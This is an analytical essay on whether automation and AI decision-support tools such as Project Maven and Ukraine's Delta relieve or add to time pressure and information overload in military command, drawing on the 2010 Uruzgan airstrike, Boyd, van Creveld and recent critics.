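# Does automation ease or worsen time pressure and information overload in military decision-making?

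## What tempo and information overload mean in military command

Military commanders direct forces by finding out what is happening, deciding what to do about it and giving orders while they can still make a difference. They have limited time, and their staffs can take in only so much information. Information overload occurs when information arrives faster than the people who must use it can assess it. Tempo is the pace at which a force observes, decides and acts, usually judged relative to its opponent. Armed forces have adopted automated tools, lately including artificial intelligence (AI), to cope with both, but soldiers and scholars disagree about whether the tools help. The problem predates these tools. In one of its best-documented cases, a 2010 airstrike in Afghanistan, people did all the sorting and judging themselves.

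### The Uruzgan strike

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers landed by helicopter near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a bomb factory. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the night from the military's investigation file in *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), an essay on his blog, Geographical Imaginations. The team could not begin its search until 06:15, so it waited and listened to intercepted radio messages calling fighters together for an attack. At 04:54 the crew of an AC-130 gunship found vehicles five to six kilometres from the nearest troops. The passengers appeared only as hot spots on the gunship's infrared picture, so the crew could not tell men from women or children and asked for a Predator drone to take a closer look.

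*Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) describes three people handling that drone's part of the mission from a base in Nevada: a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator. Information reached them by several routes at once. They watched the video, talked to each other on an intercom, and spoke by radio to the air controller, who stood beside the ground commander in Khod. Image analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video and posted their interpretations in a chat window, which the coordinator read aloud. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, one analyst watched the screen while another typed conclusions for the screeners to send on to Nevada. A Special Forces command post in Kandahar also received the video.

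At 05:36, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, the screeners reported at least one child near a vehicle, and two minutes later they reported two. The crew objected at once, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to call children than rifles. He did pass the sighting to the air controller, but as two "possible" children, and after more argument the description changed to "adolescents". The crew reported signs of hostility more readily. When they saw what looked like a scuffle beside a truck, they reported the potential use of human shields without consulting the screeners. When the passengers stopped to pray, the sensor operator took it as proof that they were Taliban.

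At 08:46 two Kiowa helicopters attacked and destroyed all three vehicles. According to Holder, the convoy was then 21 km from Khod and had been heading west for almost three hours. A contemporary Los Angeles Times report, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), put it seven miles from the ground commander. The passengers were civilians from the Hazara minority who had travelled together at night for safety. Elders from their villages named 23 dead, while US investigators counted 15 or 16.

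Overload is a less certain cause of this than the case's reputation suggests. The official summary, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), lists inaccurate reporting by the drone crew, command posts that failed to analyse the situation, and a ground commander who did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. It does not mention overload. The term best describes conditions at the Kandahar command post, where the officer on night duty usually monitored eight to ten operations at a time, had been in the job for three weeks and did not wake his superiors. His command post made no log entries for two hours after 05:36, while the drone's video played on a giant screen.

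Information overload explains the Nevada case less well. The crew received the report of children, understood it, disputed it and passed on a weaker version. Holder argues that the crew was preoccupied with building a case for a strike that the rules would permit, and so gave little thought to the possibility that it was wrong. A stream of video, radio and chat probably makes it easier to keep whatever fits an expectation and ignore the rest, but a transcript can't show how much the stream contributed. The screeners' unit had doubled every position that night, but this did not solve the problem because the extra analysts looked at the same narrow picture.

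Time was not short in the ordinary sense either, since nearly four hours passed between the first sighting and the attack. The investigating general, Timothy McHale, praised the ground commander's patience but wrote that "the time bought by that patience was wasted", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times. Time pressure and overload often occur together, but a tool or decision that relieves one can leave the other unchanged.

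### Boyd's loop and the kill chain

Much military writing about tempo goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a theorist of war and set out his ideas from the 1970s onward, mostly in briefings. Boyd described combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, often called the OODA loop. Orienting means using experience, training and expectation to make sense of what is observed. Each action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. If one force completes the cycle faster than its opponent, it can act again before the opponent has understood its previous move, so the opponent keeps giving orders for a situation that has already changed.

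Boyd emphasized orientation more than speed, which is all that popular versions of the loop keep, because orientation governs what people notice next and how they interpret it. For example, going through the loop faster would have brought the Predator crew to its mistake sooner, because once its members had concluded that a Taliban force was approaching, they read a river crossing, a stop for prayer and the arrival of a third vehicle as further evidence for it.

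The kill chain is the narrower idea, covering the steps in attacking a target. American doctrine usually lists these as finding the target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon and getting approval, attacking, and checking the effect. Armed forces have worked for decades to shorten the process. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'*, a CNA commentary by the academics Craig Jones and Helen Kinsella, sketches that history. In the Second World War, collecting images of a target and assembling the file for an air raid could take weeks or months. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away, and a launcher could be miles off by the time American radar had located it. The armed Predator, which came into use shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, carried both a camera and missiles and sent video to its operators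 within seconds, so a strike could follow a sighting within minutes. During the 2026 war with Iran, the head of US Central Command, Brad Cooper, said that AI tools could cut processes that took hours or even days to seconds.

The wartime figure covers a whole cycle of planned bombing, while Cooper's covers processing steps within a cycle and concerns tools his own command uses. Even so, the process has clearly become faster, and the slowest step has changed. When collecting pictures took weeks, it delayed everything else. At Uruzgan, the drone was overhead within minutes of the request and helicopters were available, but hours were spent trying to work out who was in the trucks.

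The sensors that shortened the chain also filled it with data. Lieutenant General David Deptula, who ran intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance for the US Air Force, warned that the service was "swimming in sensors" and might drown in the data, a line he repeated in Popular Science's *Can Technology Save the Military From a Data Deluge?*. Planning staffs have a similar problem. They draft courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses, and a research team at the U.S. Army War College (2026) argues that command posts now receive more data than people can make sense of. The team writes that officers in a hurry make arbitrary choices about what to leave out, and the commander then sees a polished product with no trace of those choices. The team is proposing its own software remedy, so it has a reason to overstate the problem, but the mechanism is plausible and would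 mean that a tidy briefing can hide overload.

### Van Creveld on the demand for information

Faster communication and better machines may not help when there is too much information for too few people. The military historian Martin van Creveld gave the classic argument for this in *Command in War* (1985), which treats the history of command, from antiquity to Vietnam, as a search for certainty about the enemy, the surroundings and one's own troops. More information does not bring a proportional gain in certainty, because it takes longer to process and the relevant part becomes harder to pick out. Better communication also leads headquarters to ask for more reports. A general who can reach a company commander by radio will want to hear from him, and the company commander then spends part of his day reporting. In van Creveld's account of Vietnam, American radios, helicopters and computers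 allowed senior officers to follow small actions closely, and the resulting traffic absorbed much of the capacity that the equipment had added.

Van Creveld argued that an organisation that lacks the information for a task can either increase its capacity to process information or rearrange itself and the task so that it needs less. It can reduce its need, for instance, by giving subordinate units self-contained jobs and the authority to carry them out. He preferred the second option.

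His evidence is a set of historical cases that he alone chose and interpreted, and he wrote before software could read a report or label an image. The Uruzgan case supports his argument only in part. The video did spread to everyone who could receive it, as he would have predicted, but the headquarters in Kandahar was hardly over-inquisitive. Its duty officer acknowledged the ground commander's messages with "Roger, Copy" and asked for nothing.

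### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Arguments about automation in war often conflate decision support systems with autonomous weapon systems. A decision support system is software that gathers, filters, ranks or drafts material for a human who makes the decision. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built and US commands use for intelligence and targeting. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The two differ in whether a human or a machine performs the critical functions of selecting and attacking a target.

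Three phrases describe a person's role in an attack. A person in the loop approves each attack. A person on the loop supervises and can stop attacks that the machine would otherwise carry out. A person out of the loop does neither. These phrases describe the person's authority, not how much the person knows. Humans were in the loop throughout the Uruzgan strike. The ground commander authorised it, the air controller cleared the helicopters and their crews fired. The crews stopped when they saw brightly coloured clothing, a sign of women and children, but by then the vehicles were burning wrecks or close to it.

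A support system can influence the choice of target even when an officer makes the decision. If software ranks forty buildings and the officer has time to examine five, the ranking largely determines which five. The officer may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it failed to flag.

The case for going further and automating the critical functions usually rests on force protection, the defense of one's own personnel, bases, vehicles, ships and aircraft against attack. Defenders find saturation attacks hardest, because more weapons arrive than they can handle one at a time. This resembles information overload, with missiles or drones in place of reports, but a defender can't put off responding to a missile the way an analyst can put off reading a report.

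### A model of arrivals and capacity

In both situations, overload occurs when information arrives faster than people can process it. For example, if five analysts each clear 30 reports an hour and 200 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 50 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 400 reports are waiting. At the analysts' combined rate of 150 an hour, a new report handled in order of arrival will wait two hours and forty minutes. That delay may be harmless for a study of enemy supply routes, but it would make a warning about a convoy useless. The higher the tempo of events, the smaller the backlog a force can tolerate.

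Now the force installs a filter that removes 60% of the reports before an analyst sees them. That leaves 80 of the 200 arriving reports, well under the 150 the analysts can handle, so the overload ends. The analysts have almost half their time free to think or to work through the backlog.

Suppose instead that the force flies more drones and intercepts more calls because software can now sort the results, and arrivals triple to 600 reports an hour. The filter still removes the same share, which leaves 240. That is 90 an hour more than the analysts can clear, so the backlog grows faster than it did before the force had the filter. The dispute over automation and overload is largely about which of these two outcomes follows. Overload returns whenever *A* × (1 − *f*) is greater than *C*, where *A* is the number of reports arriving per hour, *f* is the share the filter removes, and *C* is the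 number analysts can clear per hour. In this example, that happens when arrivals exceed 375 an hour, nearly double the original rate.

The example relies on two assumptions that favor the filter. The first is that the discarded 60% contains nothing important, although at the higher rate of collection the filter discards 360 reports an hour that no person has read, three times as many as before. The second is that the remaining reports take no longer to handle. If analysts distrust the filter and spend four minutes on each report instead of two, they can handle only 75 an hour, fewer than the 80 left from the original 200.

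Only testing can show whether a given tool saves effort. Stothart, Burland and colleagues (2020), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Systems Improve Information-Gathering Efficiency in Army Mission Command Processes?*, had participants look up answers in US Army doctrine with a commercial AI search system or by searching a folder of PDF files. The AI system made them neither faster nor more accurate, and they rated the workload about the same. A version tailored to Army vocabulary led to faster answers than the untailored one, but more of them were wrong. The software was an early prototype that has since been overtaken, so the result is weak evidence about present systems, but it is a reason to measure the filter's 60% before planning around it.

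## The case that automation relieves commanders

Supporters of automation point to how military staffs spend their time. In War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State*, the targeting officer of a small Marine task force describes preparing a strike in 2016 on a former Iraqi army depot where the Islamic State group kept weapons. The depot covered more than 45 square kilometres and had over a hundred bunkers, and he had to work out which ones the group was using. A pilot circled a drone over small parts of the site while an analyst noted any activity. The officer then watched the footage, which at least two other people had already seen, and pasted stills from it into PowerPoint. The work took several months. He believes drones that could search by themselves, with software to pick out the activity, would have cut it to weeks.

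He argues that computers process large amounts of data well, while people are better at working out what the data means and at making moral decisions, so an officer who copies screenshots is neglecting his own job to do a machine's. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes him as saying that people once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves 18 minutes for analysis. If software took over half of the gathering, analysis could have more than five hours of the same shift. The figures are Cukor's impression, not the result of a time study, and he helped build Maven, but the Marine officer's account fits them.

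In March 2026, Admiral Cooper of Central Command said AI tools sifted vast amounts of data so that leaders could "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to DefenseScoop. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. His spokesman said AI did the initial screening, which freed analysts for higher-level analysis and verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*).

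Cooper promised both smarter and faster decisions, but these goals compete for the time that automation saves. Smarter decisions require a staff to use some of that time to think, while a force that wants to outpace its enemy will use it to make the next decision. The Marine officer's argument has a similar tension. He expected better tools to let his task force collect information on far more activity and analyse it faster, but collecting more can cancel the benefit of filtering.

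### What a decision support system does

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the fullest case that automation relieves commanders. It defines an AI decision support system by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface.

Ingesting means taking in sensor reports, images, unit positions, weather, supply records and orders in whatever form they arrive, and linking related entries. If a radar detects a vehicle and a drone films it ten minutes later, linking the two reports gives an analyst one item to assess instead of two. The system then uses this data to generate information for a particular user's job. An air defender gets a list of aircraft that might be a threat and the units that could intercept them, while a supply planner sees which units will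 probably run short of ammunition. Users can also build their own displays, reports and workflows as the situation changes.

Automating means having software do the routine steps that carry out a decision. Once a person approves a target, for example, the Maven Smart System sends an artillery unit the target information and the order to fire. Interfacing means exchanging data directly with older software, such as the system that controls Army artillery, so nobody has to retype coordinates. Sharing gives other authorised users the same picture, except anything they are not cleared to see.

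Sharing intelligence can be slow because someone must first remove the secrets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told lawmakers in May 2026 that AI tools had quickly lowered the classification of intelligence during the Iran war so that drone operators could receive it, according to *Pentagon's AI push faces caution from military leaders over battlefield use* (National Herald). He also said an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in the campaign (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*). That is a commander's wartime judgement rather than a count of aircraft saved.

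The case for relief is strongest for the clerical functions. A machine that copies a grid reference correctly saves time and removes a source of error without replacing anyone's judgement. Generating is different because a list of the units most likely to run short steers its user's attention, just as a ranking of targets does. The six functions therefore don't divide into machine work and human work as neatly as the Marine officer's argument requires.

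### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, after some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan had gone unreviewed. In 2022, an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Google was an early partner in Maven but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor.

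The Army first gave the project to an intelligence brigade. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) recounts that Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations and found willing partners in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys to crises at short notice. Its commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the project by how efficiently his staff handled targets rather than by software milestones. Colonel Joseph O'Callaghan, who coordinated the corps' artillery and missile fire, led the development through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

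The corps held its first trial in August 2020. An algorithm searched commercial satellite images for an inflatable tank in the open on a training range, and the system passed the location to a Marine missile unit, which hit the tank. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) reports that this was the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified, and quotes O'Callaghan as saying the trial showed "the art of the possible". In Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, says that passing the target digitally took 743 minutes in that trial and less than one minute by August 2024.

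Cogbill was comparing the system with its own poor first prototype, so the improvement doesn't measure how much time AI saves. Soldiers without the system had other ways to pass on a location, and could presumably have done so by radio in well under 12 hours.

They did so in 90-day cycles, each tied to a military exercise, with company engineers working beside the soldiers. One soldier said bluntly early on that the tool didn't work. When a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and had the developers improve it. Probasco also found that operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. The operators could save time safely partly because they knew the tool well enough to tell when it was failing, a skill that a new user in another headquarters may not have.

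In the current system, computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite or drone video and mark them with yellow boxes. A user selects one, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, based on factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to involve eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Palantir has since added large language models, which let analysts ask questions about this material in plain English and help them develop courses of action. These features have relied on Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove in 2026 after a dispute with the company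 over limits on its use.

Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Every US combatant command had licences by early 2026, and the journalist Katrina Manson says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that all of them use it. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. Commands evidently find it useful, but user counts don't show whether officers log in because it saves time or because their headquarters now works in it.

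### Twenty people and two thousand

The most striking evidence that automation relieves commanders is a staffing figure. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Two years later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco made the stronger claim that 20 people had accomplished what required "a team of 2,000" in 2003, and they looked for other military tasks that might yield a similar gain.

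Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She doesn't report the targets per day, time per target or error rate that would show what "match" means, explaining that details of a system in active use are not appropriate to publish. The claim therefore rests on the judgement of people close to the project, and outsiders can't check it.

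Records from 2003 make the larger number doubtful. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a military public affairs article, describes the targeting cell as a 25-person team. The figure of 2,000 is close to the staffing of the air operations centre, to which the cell belonged. The U.S. Air Force's official tally, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), lists 1,966 people there on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. Probasco names no source for her number, so the connection is an inference, but it would explain why she wrote that the cell "benefitted from" these people and not that it employed them.

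Urgent targeting was the smaller part of the centre's work. In 30 days, it oversaw 41,404 flights, including flights for refuelling, transport, reconnaissance and dropping almost 32 million leaflets. In that time, coalition aircraft flew 156 missions against time-sensitive targets (limited to leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction) and another 686 against mobile or otherwise important targets. Together, these averaged about 28 missions a day.

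The 2003 cell had 25 people and the corps' cell had about 20. Comparing only the cells probably understates the gain, since the 2003 cell also relied on planners and intelligence staff elsewhere in the centre. But the corps' cell had outside help too, including satellite operators and the engineers who kept the software running. Probasco counts at least 21 companies that took part in the development. A fair comparison would treat supporting staff the same way for both cells.

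The work was different too. The 2003 cell watched a battlefield of about 500 by 700 miles, redirected aircraft in flight and tracked friendly troops to avoid hitting them. Its members also estimated the danger to civilians before each strike and looked for ways to reduce it, according to Stutz (2003) in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting*. Scarlet Dragon is an exercise that begins with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Soldiers can rehearse the checks that protect civilians, but nobody dies if they get one wrong, and no enemy is trying to deceive them.

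The 2003 cell already used computers. Orban describes an officer calling up satellite photographs, maps and lists of available aircraft and weapons with a few clicks, and the cell sometimes got support to special forces within two or three minutes. Some of the difference between 2003 and Scarlet Dragon must therefore come from two decades of progress in ordinary networks and databases.

A small artillery staff with Maven can still plausibly handle work that once needed many more people, because the software removes a lot of searching and retyping. The hundredfold ratio is much less well supported, and planners should not apply it to other tasks. The saving also may not become time for judgement, because Army leaders hope that units will make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. Shared equally among 20 people, that is 50 an hour each, or 72 seconds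 per decision.

### Proposals for ammunition and air planning

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also apply their argument to supplying artillery units with ammunition and planning air missions. They say that the tools they describe do not exist, although parts may be in development, so the benefits they list are forecasts.

The ammunition proposal follows from Maven's success. If artillery units find and engage targets faster, they run out of shells sooner unless resupply also speeds up. Suppose a unit has 600 rounds and fires 30 an hour. Its ammunition lasts 20 hours, so a resupply process that takes 15 hours is fast enough. If faster targeting doubles the rate of fire, the rounds last 10 hours, and the same process leaves the unit without ammunition for five hours.

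Supply staff forecast what units will need, collect reports of what they have, write an order and plan the delivery. They do much of this by email, chat and voice, and the stock reports are reputedly incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already holds the planned targets. If it also held current stocks, available trucks and road conditions, it could keep a draft order up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes for a person to review. This would shorten the planning, but it would not shorten the drive or increase the supply of shells. The military has begun to experiment with logistics software of this kind. During the Iran war, technical experts prototyped dozens of applications alongside US Transportation Command's operators (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

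The more ambitious proposal is for air planning. US forces plan each day's air missions in a 72-hour process called the joint air tasking cycle, whose timetable dates from the Vietnam War. The cycle's main stages overlap. The last column shows what Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would change.

| Hours before the day of flying | What the staff do | What the proposed tool would do |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into objectives | Nothing (outside the proposal) |
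| 60 to 36 | Nominate targets and rank them | Replace separate spreadsheets and slides with one current list |
| 48 to 18 | Choose weapons, then assign aircraft, crews and refuelling | Gather data on what is available and draft a schedule in minutes |
| 18 to 12 | Write the detailed orders | Produce the documents for approval |

The cycle is hard to change once it has started. The target list closes 36 hours before the flying starts, and each late addition takes aircraft from another mission, which alters the refuelling and escort plans for others. A separate process handles urgent targets, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. One of the CSET authors saw General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion, repeatedly grow frustrated at having to wait three or four days to strike a couple of dozen targets that his staff had already prepared.

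When a priority package arrives, parcel companies use software to reroute their vans. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think similar algorithms could cut the time it takes to assign aircraft from 12–18 hours to a few hours, including human review. They take the current duration from a 2005 dissertation and don't estimate how long the whole shortened cycle would take. They also doubt that software can reliably choose the weapons and tactics for each target, and would leave that to experienced planners. The comparison with parcels is limited because military targets can move to avoid attack and shoot at the aircraft. Air Force planning trials are a better test of whether machine-made plans work.

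Both proposals depend on data that the tools can't yet access. Suppose a target needs four missiles, and a squadron has two free pilots and two free aircraft that can carry two missiles each. If only the squadron knows whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile, the software may schedule a mission the pilots can't carry out, or a planner will still have to call the squadron to check.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, addresses this obstacle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote his instruction that every part of the department open its data to AI and keep catalogues of what it holds and how to get access. They see this as the best chance so far to overcome units' reluctance to share, but point out that a major defence review called for much the same thing twenty years ago. Since then, the services have made good progress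 in sharing intelligence and the positions of friendly forces, but little in sharing ammunition stocks, truck availability or pilots' qualifications. In the meantime, automation could add to the workload of small units, which would have to keep digital records current for a headquarters that gets most of the benefit.

### Delta and information for the front line

Most of these tools relieve headquarters staffs. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, extend the argument to officers in the field. They cite research showing that decisions improve with more information up to a point and then get worse, and conclude that commanders at different levels should not all receive the same information. They recommend sending detailed data up from the front and short guidance fitted to each unit's task back down.

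Their leading example is Delta, a Ukrainian system that began as a digital map and now serves all of Ukraine's military. One of its applications, Avengers, detects enemy equipment in thousands of video streams at once, and another, Vezha, processes drone footage for analysts. The article opens with a brigade intelligence officer near Bakhmut who sees only a clean display of enemy markers. He gets an alert that a suspected armoured column has halted three kilometres to the north, possibly to prepare an artillery position, and requests a strike through the same system. Analysts at headquarters study the wider pattern of enemy movement.

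This partly answers van Creveld, because Delta would process information centrally so that the officer at the front needs less of it. But there is little evidence that it relieves him. Matei and Reed describe how the system should help but don't compare officers who have it with officers who don't. The main test they cite, a NATO exercise in July 2024 in which Delta worked with 15 command systems from 10 countries, assessed compatibility rather than workload. They also acknowledge that the same flow of data could tempt senior commanders to closely supervise every tactical decision, as van Creveld thought radios and helicopters had done in Vietnam.

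An officer who receives only the alert also has little basis for questioning it. That might have helped at Uruzgan, where the drone crew used its own view of the video to argue down a warning about children. But if the alert itself is wrong, and the column is a line of civilian trucks, the officer needs the footage that the system didn't show him.

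## The case that automation adds to the pressure

Some critics doubt that automation relieves anyone for long. Thomas K. Adams (2001) gave an early version of their argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College's journal, *Parameters*. Adams predicted that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for humans to direct, and that the data from military systems would overwhelm anyone who tried to step in. Most fighting had taken place in what Adams, using Robert J. Bunker's term, called "human space", the part of the battlefield that people can see and hear. Radar had begun to move war out of that space, because crews could fire at images on a screen. The Phalanx, a US Navy gun that defends ships at close range, could already find, track and attack a target and assess the result by itself.

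Adams also pointed to the goals the Senate Armed Services Committee set in 2000, which were for a third of deep-strike aircraft to operate without crews within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles to do so within 15. The armed forces met neither goal. Even when an aircraft has no crew on board, people still make decisions about its use. At Uruzgan, more people than a cockpit could hold argued over the video from an uncrewed Predator.

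*Parameters* reprinted Adams's article in 2011, and the idea still appears in writing about "hyperwar". *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes this as a future in which human decisions may be almost entirely absent from Boyd's loop. *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) replies that analysts were already dismissing human performance in the 1960s. Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) predicts that AI will make people more important, because once software becomes good at solving a problem, a clever opponent will change the problem. Wars might then last longer instead of speeding up.

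Adams combined a claim about weapons with a claim about overload, and later critics of decision support often combine several more. They argue that easier processing leads to more collection, that more machine output means more checking, that commanders use the time they save to take more action, and that people who only supervise lose their skills and their understanding of events. A tool can cause any one of these problems without the others, and fixing one may not help with the rest.

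### More collection

When analysts have to watch every hour of video themselves, a commander has little reason to gather much more than they can watch. Software that searches video removes that limit. Ukraine's Avengers application examines thousands of streams at once, and an army that needed a person for each stream would have little use for so many. When an extra drone adds almost nothing to analysts' work, the force has a reason to fly more. Collection can then outgrow the filter, as it did when reports tripled in the example of the five analysts.

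The extra data may also be of lower quality. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that flooding decision support systems with noisy data, or data without a pattern that software can find, can "further thicken the fog of war for commanders" if nobody checks its quality. Opponents can add to the noise on purpose. A dummy tank that might once have fooled one pilot can produce a new detection each time a drone passes over it.

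Filtering also helps with only some kinds of overload. It can tidy a cluttered screen and reduce how much people have to analyse, but it can't do much when nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. A better filter would not have helped the drone crew at Uruzgan, which had the report of children but misjudged its importance.

This complaint holds only if collection can grow. If a brigade has 12 drones and no prospect of more, software that halves its analysts' reading saves them time that extra collection won't fill. Jamming, bad weather and a shortage of aircraft can all limit collection, whatever the commander chooses.

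Supporters of automation can also answer that militaries were collecting more data than their analysts could process before the software existed, which is why the Pentagon founded Project Maven. A force that refused the software would therefore still have most of the data. JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for the study of air power, argues in its AI handbook that the speed and scale of modern operations exceed human limits when staffs rely on manual processes alone. This is a good reason to adopt software that filters data, but the software does not prevent later requests for more sensors. To keep the benefit, headquarters would have to leave some of their new capacity unused, and few have a budgetary incentive to do so.

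### More checking

Suppose a staff needs two hours to assemble a target file by hand and 15 minutes to check one assembled by software. Preparing ten files a day by hand takes 20 hours. If the software produces 100 files a day, checking them takes 25 hours, so the staff is busier than before even though each file takes an eighth of the time. In general, if a task takes time *d* by hand and checking the machine's version takes time *v*, total work rises when the number of items grows by a factor greater than *d*/*v*, which is eight in this example.

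A tool can add work even if the number of items stays the same. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge studied people who supervised automated industrial plants. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites an experiment in which a system performed worse with computer aid. The operator still made all the decisions, and checking the computer added to the workload. An officer who reads all the underlying reports before approving the software's ranking is in much the same position.

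Less conscientious officers may keep up by bundling decisions together or deferring them. An article in War Room (2026), the Army War College's online journal, predicts that people will do this to relieve bottlenecks in machine-speed systems. If an officer approves 20 targets as one package, the record shows 20 approvals, but the officer may have made only one judgement.

The same worry came up in Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and a university ethics centre. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*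 (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Approving an attack is different from checking it, and a rule that requires a person's approval does not limit how many approvals that person must give in an hour.

Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, makes a broader claim in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (2026). She writes that AI systems cause cognitive overload by producing more data than people can process. Her evidence is wartime reports of rapid strikes and hasty approvals. These suggest shallow checking, but they don't establish that the software increased anyone's workload, since an officer who approves everything in seconds may have little to do.

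The best reply is that many answers are hard to find but easy to confirm. Searching 45 square kilometres for a vehicle can take an analyst days, but once software has marked one, the analyst may need only a few seconds to tell whether it is a tank or a tractor. This advantage disappears when the answer isn't visible in the image. For example, finding out who lives in a building takes about as long whether a person or a program suggested the address.

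A person checking a machine's output also needs independent information to check it against. *Who Holds the Reins?*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, describes oversight as plausible if people keep independent sources of information but possibly illusory if they rely on the same inputs as the machine. The extra screeners at Uruzgan had this problem without any AI, since they all watched the same video.

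### More action

Even when a tool is easy to check, a commander still has to decide what to do with the time it saves. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) describes the kind of thinking that could fill that time. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike would comply with international law, and a policy adviser says whether it should go ahead. Summers imagines a senior enemy commander in a compound in a densely populated area. A lawful strike on him might still split the coalition, or lose the cooperation of local people who supply it with intelligence.

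Software can't speed up that discussion much, so the discussion is vulnerable to being cut short when the other work gets faster. Suppose a target takes six hours to prepare and one hour to discuss. The discussion takes up a seventh of the total time. If software cuts the preparation to ten minutes, the same discussion takes up six-sevenths of the total and becomes the obvious place to save time.

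In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing danger to be that commanders will use AI systems as a pretext for giving up their responsibility for judgement, partly because of a belief that competition is intensifying. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that when targeting staffs pursue efficiency, they shut out things they can't count and lose insights that might lead an organisation to question its goals. A headquarters that tracks strikes per day, for example, may not notice that the strikes have stopped bringing the war closer to an end.

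In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), the political theorist Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic argue that killing with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves, encourages people to devalue those they target and weakens the moral agency of those who kill. The argument applies to decision support only where officers have stopped thinking about individual targets, which is what the other critics fear.

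Hehir says AI targeting tools also lead to "action bias", a tendency to act when waiting might be better. She describes military interfaces that resemble video games, with points for successful attacks that earn a battalion more weapons and equipment. If a battalion earns nothing for wisely calling off a strike, it has little incentive to use spare time to reconsider one.

Hehir's legal argument does not depend on haste. Under the law of war, a force weighs the expected harm to civilians separately for each strike, so it could carry out 1,000 strikes in a day, each lawful by itself, and kill thousands of civilians. Giving each strike more thought would not fully answer her objection, which is to the total. She also writes that the United States reportedly aims for 1,000 strikes an hour. If she means the Army's hope of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, she overstates it, because those decisions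 include dismissing a target.

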